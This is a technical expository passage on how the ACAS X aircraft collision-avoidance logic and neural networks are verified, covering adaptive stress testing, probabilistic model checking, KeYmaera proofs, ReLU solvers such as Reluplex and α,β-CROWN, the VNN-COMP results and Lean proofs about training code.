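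Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a near-collision scores −1,000 and an advisory −10. If two aircraft are converging in height ten seconds before they pass, giving no advisory leads to a near-collision 30% of the time, for an expected score of −300. A "climb" advisory cuts that risk to 1%, which raises the expected score to −20 (−10 for the advisory and −10 for the remaining risk). If the aircraft are not converging, giving no advisory scores 0, so it is better to stay silent.

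Another ten seconds earlier, the aircraft are in a state from which they have a 30% chance of converging. Giving no alert scores 0.3 × (−20) = −6. An immediate "climb" cuts the risk of a near-collision to 0.1% but always requires an alert, so it scores −10 − 1 = −11. The table therefore gives no alert, although waiting triples the risk from 0.1% to 0.3%. Real pilots would probably accept that trade, because otherwise they would get many alerts about aircraft that were never going to hit them. But the advice at a given moment may be unsafe unless the system follows it up.

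The real table covers 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 101 horizontal distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 states of the previous advisory, which makes 648,591,384,375 combinations. ACAS X covers them with two smaller tables of 698,819 and 38,053,125 entries, which it uses one after the other. In flight it interpolates between the nearest entries, then adjusts the result for factors the table leaves out, such as the ground and the advice given to other aircraft.

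### Searching for the likeliest failure

The most direct check is to run ACAS X through millions of random encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a statistical model of US air traffic from radar data and drew encounters from it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports some of the results. In nearly 6 million encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 2.18 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.74 in 10,000 with ACAS X. In another set of 75 million, the probabilities were 4.36 and 3.63 in 10,000. In a third set, ACAS X alerted about half as often as TCAS.

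These figures are good evidence that ACAS X is the better system, to the extent that the traffic model is realistic. They are less useful for understanding why it still fails, because the simulations produce thousands of uneventful encounters for every near-collision. Lee and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to search for failures directly. Their method, adaptive stress testing, is a form of falsification that looks for the most likely failure rather than the worst one. This matters because almost any system fails if another pilot behaves implausibly enough.

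Write s for the state of the simulation and x for the random choices made in one second, here how the pilots turn, climb or change speed when they are free to do so. The search tries to maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(xₙ | sₙ)

over all runs that end in a near-collision. The search program receives log p(x | s) as a reward at each step, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. A run whose three steps have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 (product 0.027) therefore beats one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 (product 0.01) if both end in a near-collision. At the end, the program gets a bonus for a near-collision, or a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if there was none. The penalty guides the search much as the robustness score did for TaxiNet.

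The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program. The testers could restart it, but they could not read its internal state or set it to a chosen value. They got round this by controlling the seeds of the random number generator. The same seed always produces the same random choices, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds from the start. It stores the seeds it has tried in a tree, and at each branch either tries a new one or picks the existing one with the highest value of

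Q + c √(ln N / n)

Q is the average reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the search has chosen that seed there, and c was 100. At a branch with 100 visits, a seed chosen 50 times gets a bonus of 30, while a seed chosen only twice gets a bonus of 152. The search therefore concentrates on promising runs but keeps returning to those it has explored less.

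Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches with two aircraft, each with 2,000 simulated runs of up to 50 seconds. They assumed perfect sensors and pilots who comply exactly, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after later ones. Eighteen searches found a near-collision, while plain random sampling found none in the same computing time. The 18% does not measure how often ACAS X fails in service, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to conflict and the search was designed to cause near-collisions. The search may also have missed failures from the other 82 starting positions.

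Several failures came from unlucky timing. In one, ACAS X told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before the pilot reacted. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below, and a reversed advisory came too late. Other failures involved fast turns, or pilots who did the opposite of the advice before they began to follow it. Lee and colleagues consider most of these cases extremely rare in practice. Making ACAS X intervene earlier would prevent some of them but would also give other pilots more alerts.

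With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found a near-collision. One group of failures arose because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. If A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A, every pair has a consistent plan, but each aircraft has to go both up and down. Normally only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others go round it. In these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, were given the same instruction, and kept flying towards each other. The developers of TCAS and ACAS X already knew about this problem and were working on it.

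The same method can compare two systems by running two simulators with the same seeds and rewarding runs in which only one system fails. From 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 near-collisions with a later prototype of ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that the prototype avoided. The 28 came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22, so these counts are weak evidence about which system is safer. The individual cases are more informative. In some, TCAS warned both pilots early enough, while ACAS X delayed until too little time remained, which is the weakness we would expect from the scores.

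### Model checking and borrowed probabilities

Once the table is fixed, it determines the advisory in every state, so the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain. A probabilistic model checker can then compute the chance of a near-collision using the same equation as for TaxiNet. In the example above, the aircraft converge with probability 0.3 and the late advisory fails with probability 0.01, so the chance of a near-collision is 0.3%.

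Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou took this approach in 2014. They analysed a Markov decision process based on the designers' own and investigated the probability of several undesirable events. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) mainly objects that such an analysis inherits many of the assumptions behind ACAS X and has to be redone in full for each new version.

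Inheriting the designers' assumptions is a serious problem. Suppose the aircraft in the example really converge 60% of the time instead of 30%. The true risk with the late advisory is then 0.6%, and the table should have advised a climb at once, because silence now scores −12 and an immediate climb advisory scores −11. A model checker that takes the 30% from the designers will still confirm a risk of 0.3%. It can reveal consequences of the model that the designers didn't foresee, such as a high chance of contradictory advice, but not errors in the model itself.

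Discretisation causes errors too. An aircraft that climbs at 1,500 feet per minute rises 25 feet per second, but the table's heights near the aircraft are 50 feet apart. A model can fit this motion to the grid by letting the aircraft jump 50 feet with probability ½ each second and otherwise stay at the same height. After four seconds, the real aircraft is 100 feet higher. The modelled aircraft has risen exactly 100 feet with probability 6/16 and has not moved with probability 1/16. The average is right, but the spread also matters for near-collisions, which have a limit of 100 feet.

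Lee and colleagues note that exhaustive methods had so far worked only on simplified versions of ACAS X or parts of it. Their examples include the 2014 team's later work and a 2016 study by Gardner, Genin and colleagues that also used probabilistic model checking.

### When "climb" is safe

Jeannin and colleagues identified the positions in which an advisory is safe however the pilot carries it out, and proved the result for continuous motion, without using the designers' probabilities or grid. They examined the table's recommendations only after completing this proof.

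They used KeYmaera, and later KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the driving studies. The discrete decision here is the choice of advisory, and differential equations describe the flight that follows:

r′ = −c,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a,  as long as v ≥ u or a ≥ g/4

Here r is the horizontal distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), c the closing speed, h the intruder's height above our aircraft, v our climb rate relative to the intruder's, and a our vertical acceleration. The final condition defines compliance with an advisory to climb at u or faster. Until our aircraft reaches that rate, it must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. The condition doesn't otherwise restrict the pilot, so infinitely many flight paths comply.

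One path is enough to find the safe positions, because every other compliant path lies on or above it. On this lowest path the aircraft accelerates at exactly g/4 until it reaches u, then climbs steadily. An intruder that passes below every puck along this path is also below the pucks along all the others. If the intruder is far enough away for our aircraft to reach u before they meet, "climb" is safe when

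h < u(r − 500)/c − (u − v)²/(2 · g/4) − 100

The first term is the height our aircraft would gain, at the full climb rate, before the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally. The second is the height it loses by taking time to reach that rate, and the third is half the height of the puck.

Take the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", so u = 25 feet per second. Both aircraft are flying level, 8,500 feet apart, and closing at 800 feet per second. The intruder comes within 500 feet after 10 seconds, and g/4 is about 8.05 feet per second squared:

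h < 250 − 38.8 − 100 ≈ 111

"Climb" is therefore safe if the intruder is below our aircraft or less than 111 feet above it. If the intruder is 150 feet above, a pilot who complies as slowly as the rules allow will have climbed 211 feet by the time it arrives, and the two aircraft will pass only 61 feet apart.

This assumes that the pilot reacts instantly. In their 2015 comparison with the table, Jeannin and colleagues also considered a delay of three seconds, in which the pilot might accelerate the wrong way at up to g/3. The same encounter then looks quite different:

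| What the pilot does first | Change in height when the intruder arrives | "Climb" is safe if the intruder is |
|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | +211 feet | Less than 111 feet above |
| Flies level for 3 seconds | +136 feet | Less than 36 feet above |
| Accelerates downwards at g/3 for 3 seconds | −76 feet | More than 176 feet below |

The bottom row covers pilots who dive when told to climb. Few pilots would do this, but adaptive stress testing produced the same behaviour when it made pilots manoeuvre against the advice. Simulation can assign the dive a low probability, but the proof has no probabilities, so it must either allow the dive or exclude it.

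To prove the theorem, the team used the safe region as the invariant. If the intruder is in the region for the current advisory, it stays there while the pilot complies, and ACAS X may switch only to another advisory whose region contains the intruder. The team wrote the region in two ways. The first version, which made the proof easier, requires the intruder to be outside the puck on the lowest path at every future time. The second is a list of inequalities like the one above, which a computer can check quickly. The team proved the two versions equivalent. Tarski's result means that an algorithm could in principle turn the first version into the second, but with up to 18 variables no current algorithm finishes in reasonable time. The team therefore derived the inequalities by hand from the geometry. Most of the proof effort went into simplifying arithmetic into a form the software could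 handle.

### Fifteen billion disagreements

The team then compared the regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points. They counted a point as a disagreement if the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advisory was. With a three-second delay there were 15.2 billion disagreements (2.3%), and with no delay 15.6 billion (2.4%).

The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory is provably safe, so ACAS X is not necessarily safe at all of them. Not all of the 15 billion points represent dangerous advice, either. The theorem assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often issues no advisory or a mild one, then a stronger one later if necessary. Engineers turned many of the disagreements into test encounters for the full system, which resolved many of them by issuing later advisories. The developers regarded the resolved cases as false alarms.

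For the 2016 paper, the team therefore proved a second theorem, about advisories that are either safe or can still be made safe by a later one. They calculated the highest and lowest paths the aircraft could follow before the pilot acts on a second advisory, and checked whether the strongest advisory available at that point would still avoid the intruder. The number of disagreements fell to between 32 million and 899 million (0.005% to 0.14% of the table), depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

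In one of these cases, our aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute. An intruder 300 feet higher is descending at 3,000, and the two are 1,500 feet apart horizontally, closing at only 90 feet per second. The intruder will pass about 388 feet to one side, so its path through the puck is 2 × √(500² − 388²) ≈ 630 feet long, and it stays within range for 630/90 = 7 seconds. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. Even if ACAS X then orders its fastest descent, 2,500 feet per minute, the intruder is still descending faster, and the vertical gap shrinks to about 75 feet before the aircraft separate. If the first advisory had been to climb, later advisories could have kept them apart.

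Some disagreements pointed to an actual fault. In a case from 2015, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet after about 22 seconds. Ours is climbing at 50 feet per second and the intruder, 1,200 feet above, is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot did anything, they would cross in height after 12 seconds and be about 1,000 feet apart when they met. Instead the table says "do not climb". Our aircraft levels off after rising 155 feet, the intruder descends 1,111 feet, and they meet

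1,200 − 155 − 1,111 = −66

feet apart. The advice causes the near-collision unless ACAS X later corrects it. The team traced this largely to inaccurate estimates of the time until the aircraft meet, and the developers set about improving those estimates.

The number of disagreements is a poor measure of danger. In the 2016 comparison, it fell for some longer pilot delays. This happened because more positions had no safe advisory as the delay grew, and such positions can't count as disagreements.

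Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between the table's points. Suppose advisory A scores 0 at one point and −10 at the next, B scores −10 and 0, and C scores −4 at both. A has the highest score at the first point and B at the second. Halfway between them, A and B both score −5 and C still scores −4, so ACAS X chooses C. Checking only the two points would miss this. The comparison also leaves out sensor errors, turning aircraft, third aircraft, and the adjustments ACAS X makes for the ground and for coordination.

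### An intruder that manoeuvres

Both theorems assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, partly lifted this restriction by treating the encounter as a game. A confused intruder pilot might cause a collision by accident, and a strategy that beats every possible opponent covers that case too. The 2014 model-checking study instead had the intruder follow a random walk, an assumption they call implausible.

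In the simplest game with vertical manoeuvres, our pilot chooses an acceleration without knowing the intruder's, which may change at any time but never exceeds some limit k. The winning strategy is to accelerate upwards at g/4 + k. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards as hard as it can, our aircraft still gains on it at

(g/4 + k) − k = g/4

This is the relative acceleration the original proof relied on, so the original safe region still applies. The strategy requires our aircraft to be more manoeuvrable than the intruder, and no guarantee is possible without a limit of this kind.

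The trade-off is that while Jeannin and colleagues proved that every way of complying with a safe advisory avoids the intruder, Cleaveland and colleagues proved only that our pilot has at least one way of flying that does. In the simplest game, that way is rather extreme, because the pilot keeps accelerating at k after reaching the advised climb rate, in case the intruder is doing the same. With k = g/8, ten seconds of this would add 2,400 feet per minute to the climb rate, even if the intruder never manoeuvred.

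The proof for this game has 196 steps written by hand, and KeYmaera X checks it in 35 seconds. When the game includes follow-up advisories, the proof needs 2,782 steps and takes 23 minutes to check. Cleaveland and colleagues also let the intruder change its closing speed or direction, but only in a model without follow-up advisories. They left combining the two features for future work.

### The three checks side by side

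| | Adaptive stress testing (Lee and colleagues) | Probabilistic model checking (von Essen and Giannakopoulou) | Theorem proving and table comparison (Jeannin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they modelled | The compiled program in a simulator, with two or three aircraft | A discretised decision process based on the designers' own | Continuous flight of two aircraft, and the table at its stored points |
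| Assumptions about pilots | Exact compliance after 5 seconds, then 3 | Largely those of the designers' model | Any compliant path, after delays of up to 5 seconds |
| What they found | Near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft and 25 of 100 three-aircraft searches | Probabilities of undesirable events in the model | About 15 billion entries with unsafe advice, most of them correctable later |
| Effort | 1,000 to 2,000 simulated runs per search | Full repetition for each new version | Hand-written proofs, then 8 days on 480 processor cores for the 2016 comparison |

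Only the simulation could reveal the three-aircraft conflict, because the other checks in the table did not cover coordination between three aircraft. Finding it required testing the compiled program with the messages that aircraft send each other. Model checking is required to calculate a probability over every path through a model, including paths too rare to sample.

Only the proof could establish that an advisory is safe for every compliant pilot. It also shows whether ACAS X could have done better. Lee and colleagues describe an encounter in which one aircraft is trapped between two others, and they couldn't tell whether any advice would have saved it. In the table comparison, by contrast, each disagreement is by definition a case where some advisory would have been safe under the theorem's assumptions.

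Finding the fault in "do not climb" did not require a proof, since the ACAS X developers independently found a very similar case by simulation and were already fixing it. The comparison had the advantage of checking every stored point, so it could show how widespread such cases were. The developers also combined the methods by using the disagreements as starting points for simulated encounters, and found which disagreements the full system could resolve.

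Jeannin and colleagues also proposed using the safe regions inside ACAS X itself. The designers could penalise unsafe advice when they compute the table, or a monitor could check each advisory in flight and replace an unsafe one with a provably safe one if one exists. The monitor would give the strongest guarantee, but it would have to use the second, more tolerant theorem. If it used the first, it would reject billions of table entries where ACAS X waits by design, and pilots would receive many of the alerts that the table was designed to avoid.

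## Neural networks: automatic solvers and proof assistants

ACAS X keeps its scores in a table, so Jeannin and colleagues could compare each entry with the regions they had proved safe. A neural network can't be checked this way because it calculates its output from the input and from thousands or billions of numbers called weights, which a training program sets. But once training ends, the network is a fixed formula made of simple arithmetic, which a program can analyze.

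Automatic solvers verify properties of one trained network at a time. Proof assistants can check proofs about every network of a given kind, or about the training program, but using them takes much more human work.

### Bounding a formula with bends in it

The most common building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)). Each layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a ReLU to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer.

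Take a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

We want to prove that y ≤ 1. The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value each part can take. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that y ≤ 1, because the method treats the two units as independent even though both depend on the same x, which can't be 1 and −1 at once.

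Splitting the problem at x = 0 proves the bound. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is at most 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and y is at most 1. The other half works the same way.

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU(z) stays on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For our two units, this gives (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is 1 because the x terms cancel. Carrying such lines through a network layer by layer is called linear bound propagation.

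A unit with a negative weight needs a line below its graph instead, and here there is a choice. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. Suppose we want to prove that f ≤ 0 for

f = x + ½ − 2 ReLU(x + ½) + 2 ReLU(x − ½)

With α = 0 the method proves only that f ≤ 2.5, and with α = 1 that f ≤ 0.5. The best slope, α = ¾, gives f ≤ 0.25, so no choice of slope is enough. But if we split at x = −½, both units output 0 on the left, where f = x + ½ ≤ 0. On the right, the first unit passes its input through and the line for the second is (x + ½)/3, which gives

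f ≤ −(x + ½) + ⅔(x + ½) = −⅓(x + ½) ≤ 0

This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. It is complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, because each unit is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, outputting 0. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and linear programming can answer the question.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) use logic to search the same cases. They combine a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false choices, with a solver for one subject, here linear arithmetic. The user asks for a counterexample, an x in the range with f > 0. The SAT solver chooses which units are active, and the arithmetic solver checks whether such an x exists. If the unit for x − ½ is active and the unit for x + ½ is inactive, x must be at least ½ and at most −½. This is impossible, so the solver records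 the conflict and never tries that pair of choices again. In a large network, one such record can rule out a huge number of combinations.

In the worst case, a solver may still have to go through nearly all of them, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A claimed counterexample is easy to check, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Let inputs between 0 and 1 stand for true-or-false variables. For the clause "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values such as 0.5, add the units in

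ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

which is 0 only when a is exactly 0 or 1. A solver that could always answer questions about such networks quickly could also solve any puzzle of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

Most of the early progress came on a set of 45 networks that researchers trained to replace the score table in ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises turns. Each network has five inputs that describe the encounter, 300 units in six layers, and five outputs, one score for each possible advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One requirement is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

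Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten such properties in 2017 with their SMT solver Reluplex, and proved that the problem is NP-complete. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It allows a unit's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, corrects these inconsistencies one unit at a time, and splits a unit into cases only if the corrections keep failing. Checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

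The same networks are now routine in the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the latest edition three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45. Faster hardware accounts for part of this, since most tools now run on graphics processors. The search still matters too, because SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that computes bounds without splitting, answered only 92 of the 186.

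In 47 of the 186 cases, the network violated the property. A network that satisfies all ten properties might still steer into another aircraft, because each property covers only a single piece of advice and not the flight that follows.

### What the solvers could do in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN, a tool based on linear bound propagation and branch and bound, came first with 3,164 correct answers (93.8%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the year before, when seven tools completed the competition. The 2026 edition lists 13 tools.

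The overall percentage depends heavily on which questions people submit, and nearly a third of them came from one set about small text classifiers. The individual sets are more informative:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with stability certificate | 275 | About 27 seconds on average | 80 of 80 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
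| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The questions about VGG-16 range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and changing a few pixels leaves most units in the same mode, so the solver has few cases to split. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they multiply computed quantities by each other, which ReLU networks never do. On the traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property.

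Some of the strongest requirements in the competition apply to the smallest networks. In one set of 12 problems, tools must determine whether a learned safety certificate holds in every state of a control system, including after the system has moved. Three tools settled all 12, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and the systems have two to six state variables.

### Wrong answers

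Solvers, like other programs, have bugs. A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guesses gains points only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. Counting missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong answers, NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and α,β-CROWN 1. An early prototype called Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples.

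These counts are probably too low, because a false claim that a property holds is harder to catch than a false report of a violation. The organisers can check a reported violation by running the network on the tool's counterexample. They can fault a claim that a property holds only when another tool finds a valid counterexample or the benchmark's designer knows the correct answer. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may have been better at this task, but the designers had already removed the images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools.

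Two other benchmark sets address this problem. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, which have up to 100 variables, so the worst case is not typical. The other set contains counterexamples that its designers hid where standard attacks would miss them. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on this set, and α,β-CROWN, whose team designed it, gave its only wrong answer there.

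Rounding causes a subtler problem. Most solvers model networks using exact real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000 because the 1 is too small to register. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs can therefore compute different outputs from the same network by adding in a different order, and near a decision boundary, an input that violates a property in one program can satisfy it in the other. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer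 no longer counted against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because their reference computation is also rounded.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions with no recorded errors, although errors could be found only in answers that somebody was able to check. Its developers built it in two months with the programming agent Claude Code.

### Small boxes around test images

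Many of the questions, including those about the vision transformers, concern local robustness. Given a test image x₀ and a small number ε, the solver must prove that

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then the network gives x and x₀ the same class

where i runs over the colour values of all the pixels. For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, so each colour value may change by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People can't see such a change, and a network that reacts to it has a real fault.

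But this is a weak specification. It covers only a tiny box around each chosen image, and turning the camera slightly or moving a shadow changes many pixels by far more than one step. A network that labels every image a cat is also perfectly robust. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies both correctly and provably robustly. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, so if the designers did not choose the images carefully, many proofs of robustness would show only that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the box.

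Better solvers would also change what we know about existing networks. In one comparison of two image classifiers at ε = 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and a wider version 60.3%. The solver ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for the standard network and on 14.3% for the wider one. If the networks are robust on all of those images, the figures become 72.6% and 74.6%, so we can't tell which network is more robust.

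One alternative is to describe the inputs by something more meaningful than pixels. In a set of 60 questions about aircraft taxiing, an image generator supplies the controller's input, as in the work of Akinwande and colleagues. The solver varies the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that control the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions. The proofs apply only to images the generator can produce.

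Current language models are far larger than these networks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as the competition's small vision transformers. Those transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify.

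The text classifiers show how researchers currently work around this. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden units uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. To build a specification, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence, mapped them to points in the 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around them. The solver checks whether the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The check succeeded in only 418 of 1,080 cases. A failure may occur at a point that no sentence maps to, and a success doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box. The language model is also part of the trusted base.

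Even if solvers could handle much larger networks, nobody has a formula for "harmful advice" to put in place of the box.

### A theorem about every model

A solver checks one network whose weights are fixed, but someone who writes a training program wants to know that it works for every network that people will train with it.

Training tries to reduce a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly the network with weights θ performs. The gradient ∇L(θ) describes how the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient is usually too slow or impossible, so the program uses a random estimate g(θ). The estimate is unbiased if its average over all random draws is the true gradient:

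E[g(θ)] = ∇L(θ)

It is easy to get the gradient wrong when a model draws random numbers. Suppose a model draws a number z from a bell curve with mean θ and variance 1, and the loss is the average of z². This average is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. A programmer who draws z and then treats it as a constant gets a gradient of 0 every time. The program runs without an error message, but θ never changes. The correct method is to write z as θ + e, where e comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative of (θ + e)² with respect to θ is 2(θ + e), which averages to 2θ.

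The correct method moves the derivative inside the average, which isn't always valid. If the loss is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the derivative is 0 at almost every z, even though the average loss rises steadily with θ. A general theorem therefore has to state roughly that E[g(θ)] = ∇L(θ) for all weights θ and every model that satisfies certain conditions. Because a model can contain any suitable functions and probability distributions, the theorem quantifies over functions, which requires higher-order logic or a logic at least as expressive, such as Lean's.

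In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), Selsam, Liang and Dill used Lean to prove a theorem of this kind about Certigrad, their system for training models that contain random steps. They wrote the program and the proof together, so that a mistake like the one with z would block the proof instead of silently spoiling the training. They then used Certigrad to train a network that generates images, and the network performed about as well as the same model in Google's TensorFlow.

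Certigrad's theorem is about real numbers, but the running program uses floating-point numbers and an unverified library for matrix arithmetic. The results can differ greatly. For example, the function log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU, is very close to 100 when z = 100, but e¹⁰⁰ is too large to represent in 32-bit floating point, so calculating the formula directly gives infinity. Programmers know how to rearrange the formula to avoid this, but a theorem about real numbers doesn't show whether they have, because the two formulas are equal over the real numbers.

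*TorchLean* (2026) addresses this gap by defining networks in Lean, so that the same definition is used to run a network and to prove properties of it. It also includes an explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic and bound propagation of the kind described above.

Other recent work formalises learning theory, which asks how much worse a network may do on new data than on its training data. Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) proved a standard bound of this type in Lean, in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. A simpler bound shows what such theorems offer. If training chooses among N possible rules using n independent examples, then with 95% confidence the error rates on old and new data differ by at most

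√(ln(40N)/(2n))

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the bound is 2.3 percentage points. A network with 4,000 weights of 32 bits each can be any of 2¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰ rules. At that size, the bound is 211 percentage points, which rules out nothing. Rademacher complexity often gives better bounds because it measures how well the rules can fit random labels instead of counting the rules. A bound proved correct in Lean may still be too loose to use.

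### Checking the solver's work

Proof assistants can also make solvers more trustworthy. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a solver finds that a property holds, it can output a checkable certificate, which records the splits it made and, for each case, how to combine the inequalities into a contradiction.

For the function f above, the certificate would contain one split, at x = −½, and two multipliers for the right-hand case, 2 and ⅓. The checker takes f = −(x + ½) + 2 ReLU(x − ½), adds 2 times the inequality ReLU(x − ½) ≤ (x + ½)/3, and adds ⅓ times the inequality 0 ≤ x + ½. Everything on the right cancels, leaving f ≤ 0. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the split or the multipliers, and it can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the solver don't matter.

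Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou, Reluplex's successor, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The first checker was an ordinary C++ program, which could itself have bugs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it accepts only valid certificates. This checker guards against errors in the solver, as Isabelle's proof kernel guards against errors in its tactics.

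A certificate can be very long, because it needs an entry for every case the solver considered. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. If it did, others could check ACT's 200 claims about the vision transformers. The certificates would still be about the network as a formula over real numbers, so someone would have to show separately that the results hold for the program that runs.

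### A network on the pedals

The other way to join the two is to let a proof assistant handle the physics and a solver handle the network. Suppose a neural network N replaces the hand-written controller of the braking car. The theorem from that example covers every controller that accelerates only into states from which the car can still stop. So the only new question is whether N is such a controller:

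for all d and v with v² ≤ 8d: if N(d, v) is "accelerate", then (v + 4)² ≤ 8(d − v − 2) and v + 4 ≤ 40

This is a question about the network's output on a region of inputs, with no mention of future times or motion, as solvers require. If N accelerates when the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the solver can return that state as a counterexample. If there is no counterexample, then by the theorem the car never hits the wall, however long it drives.

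Most solvers accept only linear constraints, but v² is a curve. Between 16 and 20 m/s, the line 36v − 320 lies above v² and the line 36v − 324 lies below it, each by at most 4. Replacing the curve with suitable lines makes the solver check a few more states than necessary and apply a slightly stricter condition to each, so a "yes" is still valid. The error here is at most half a metre of distance. If the solver reports a false alarm inside that margin, halving the range of speeds cuts the error to a quarter.

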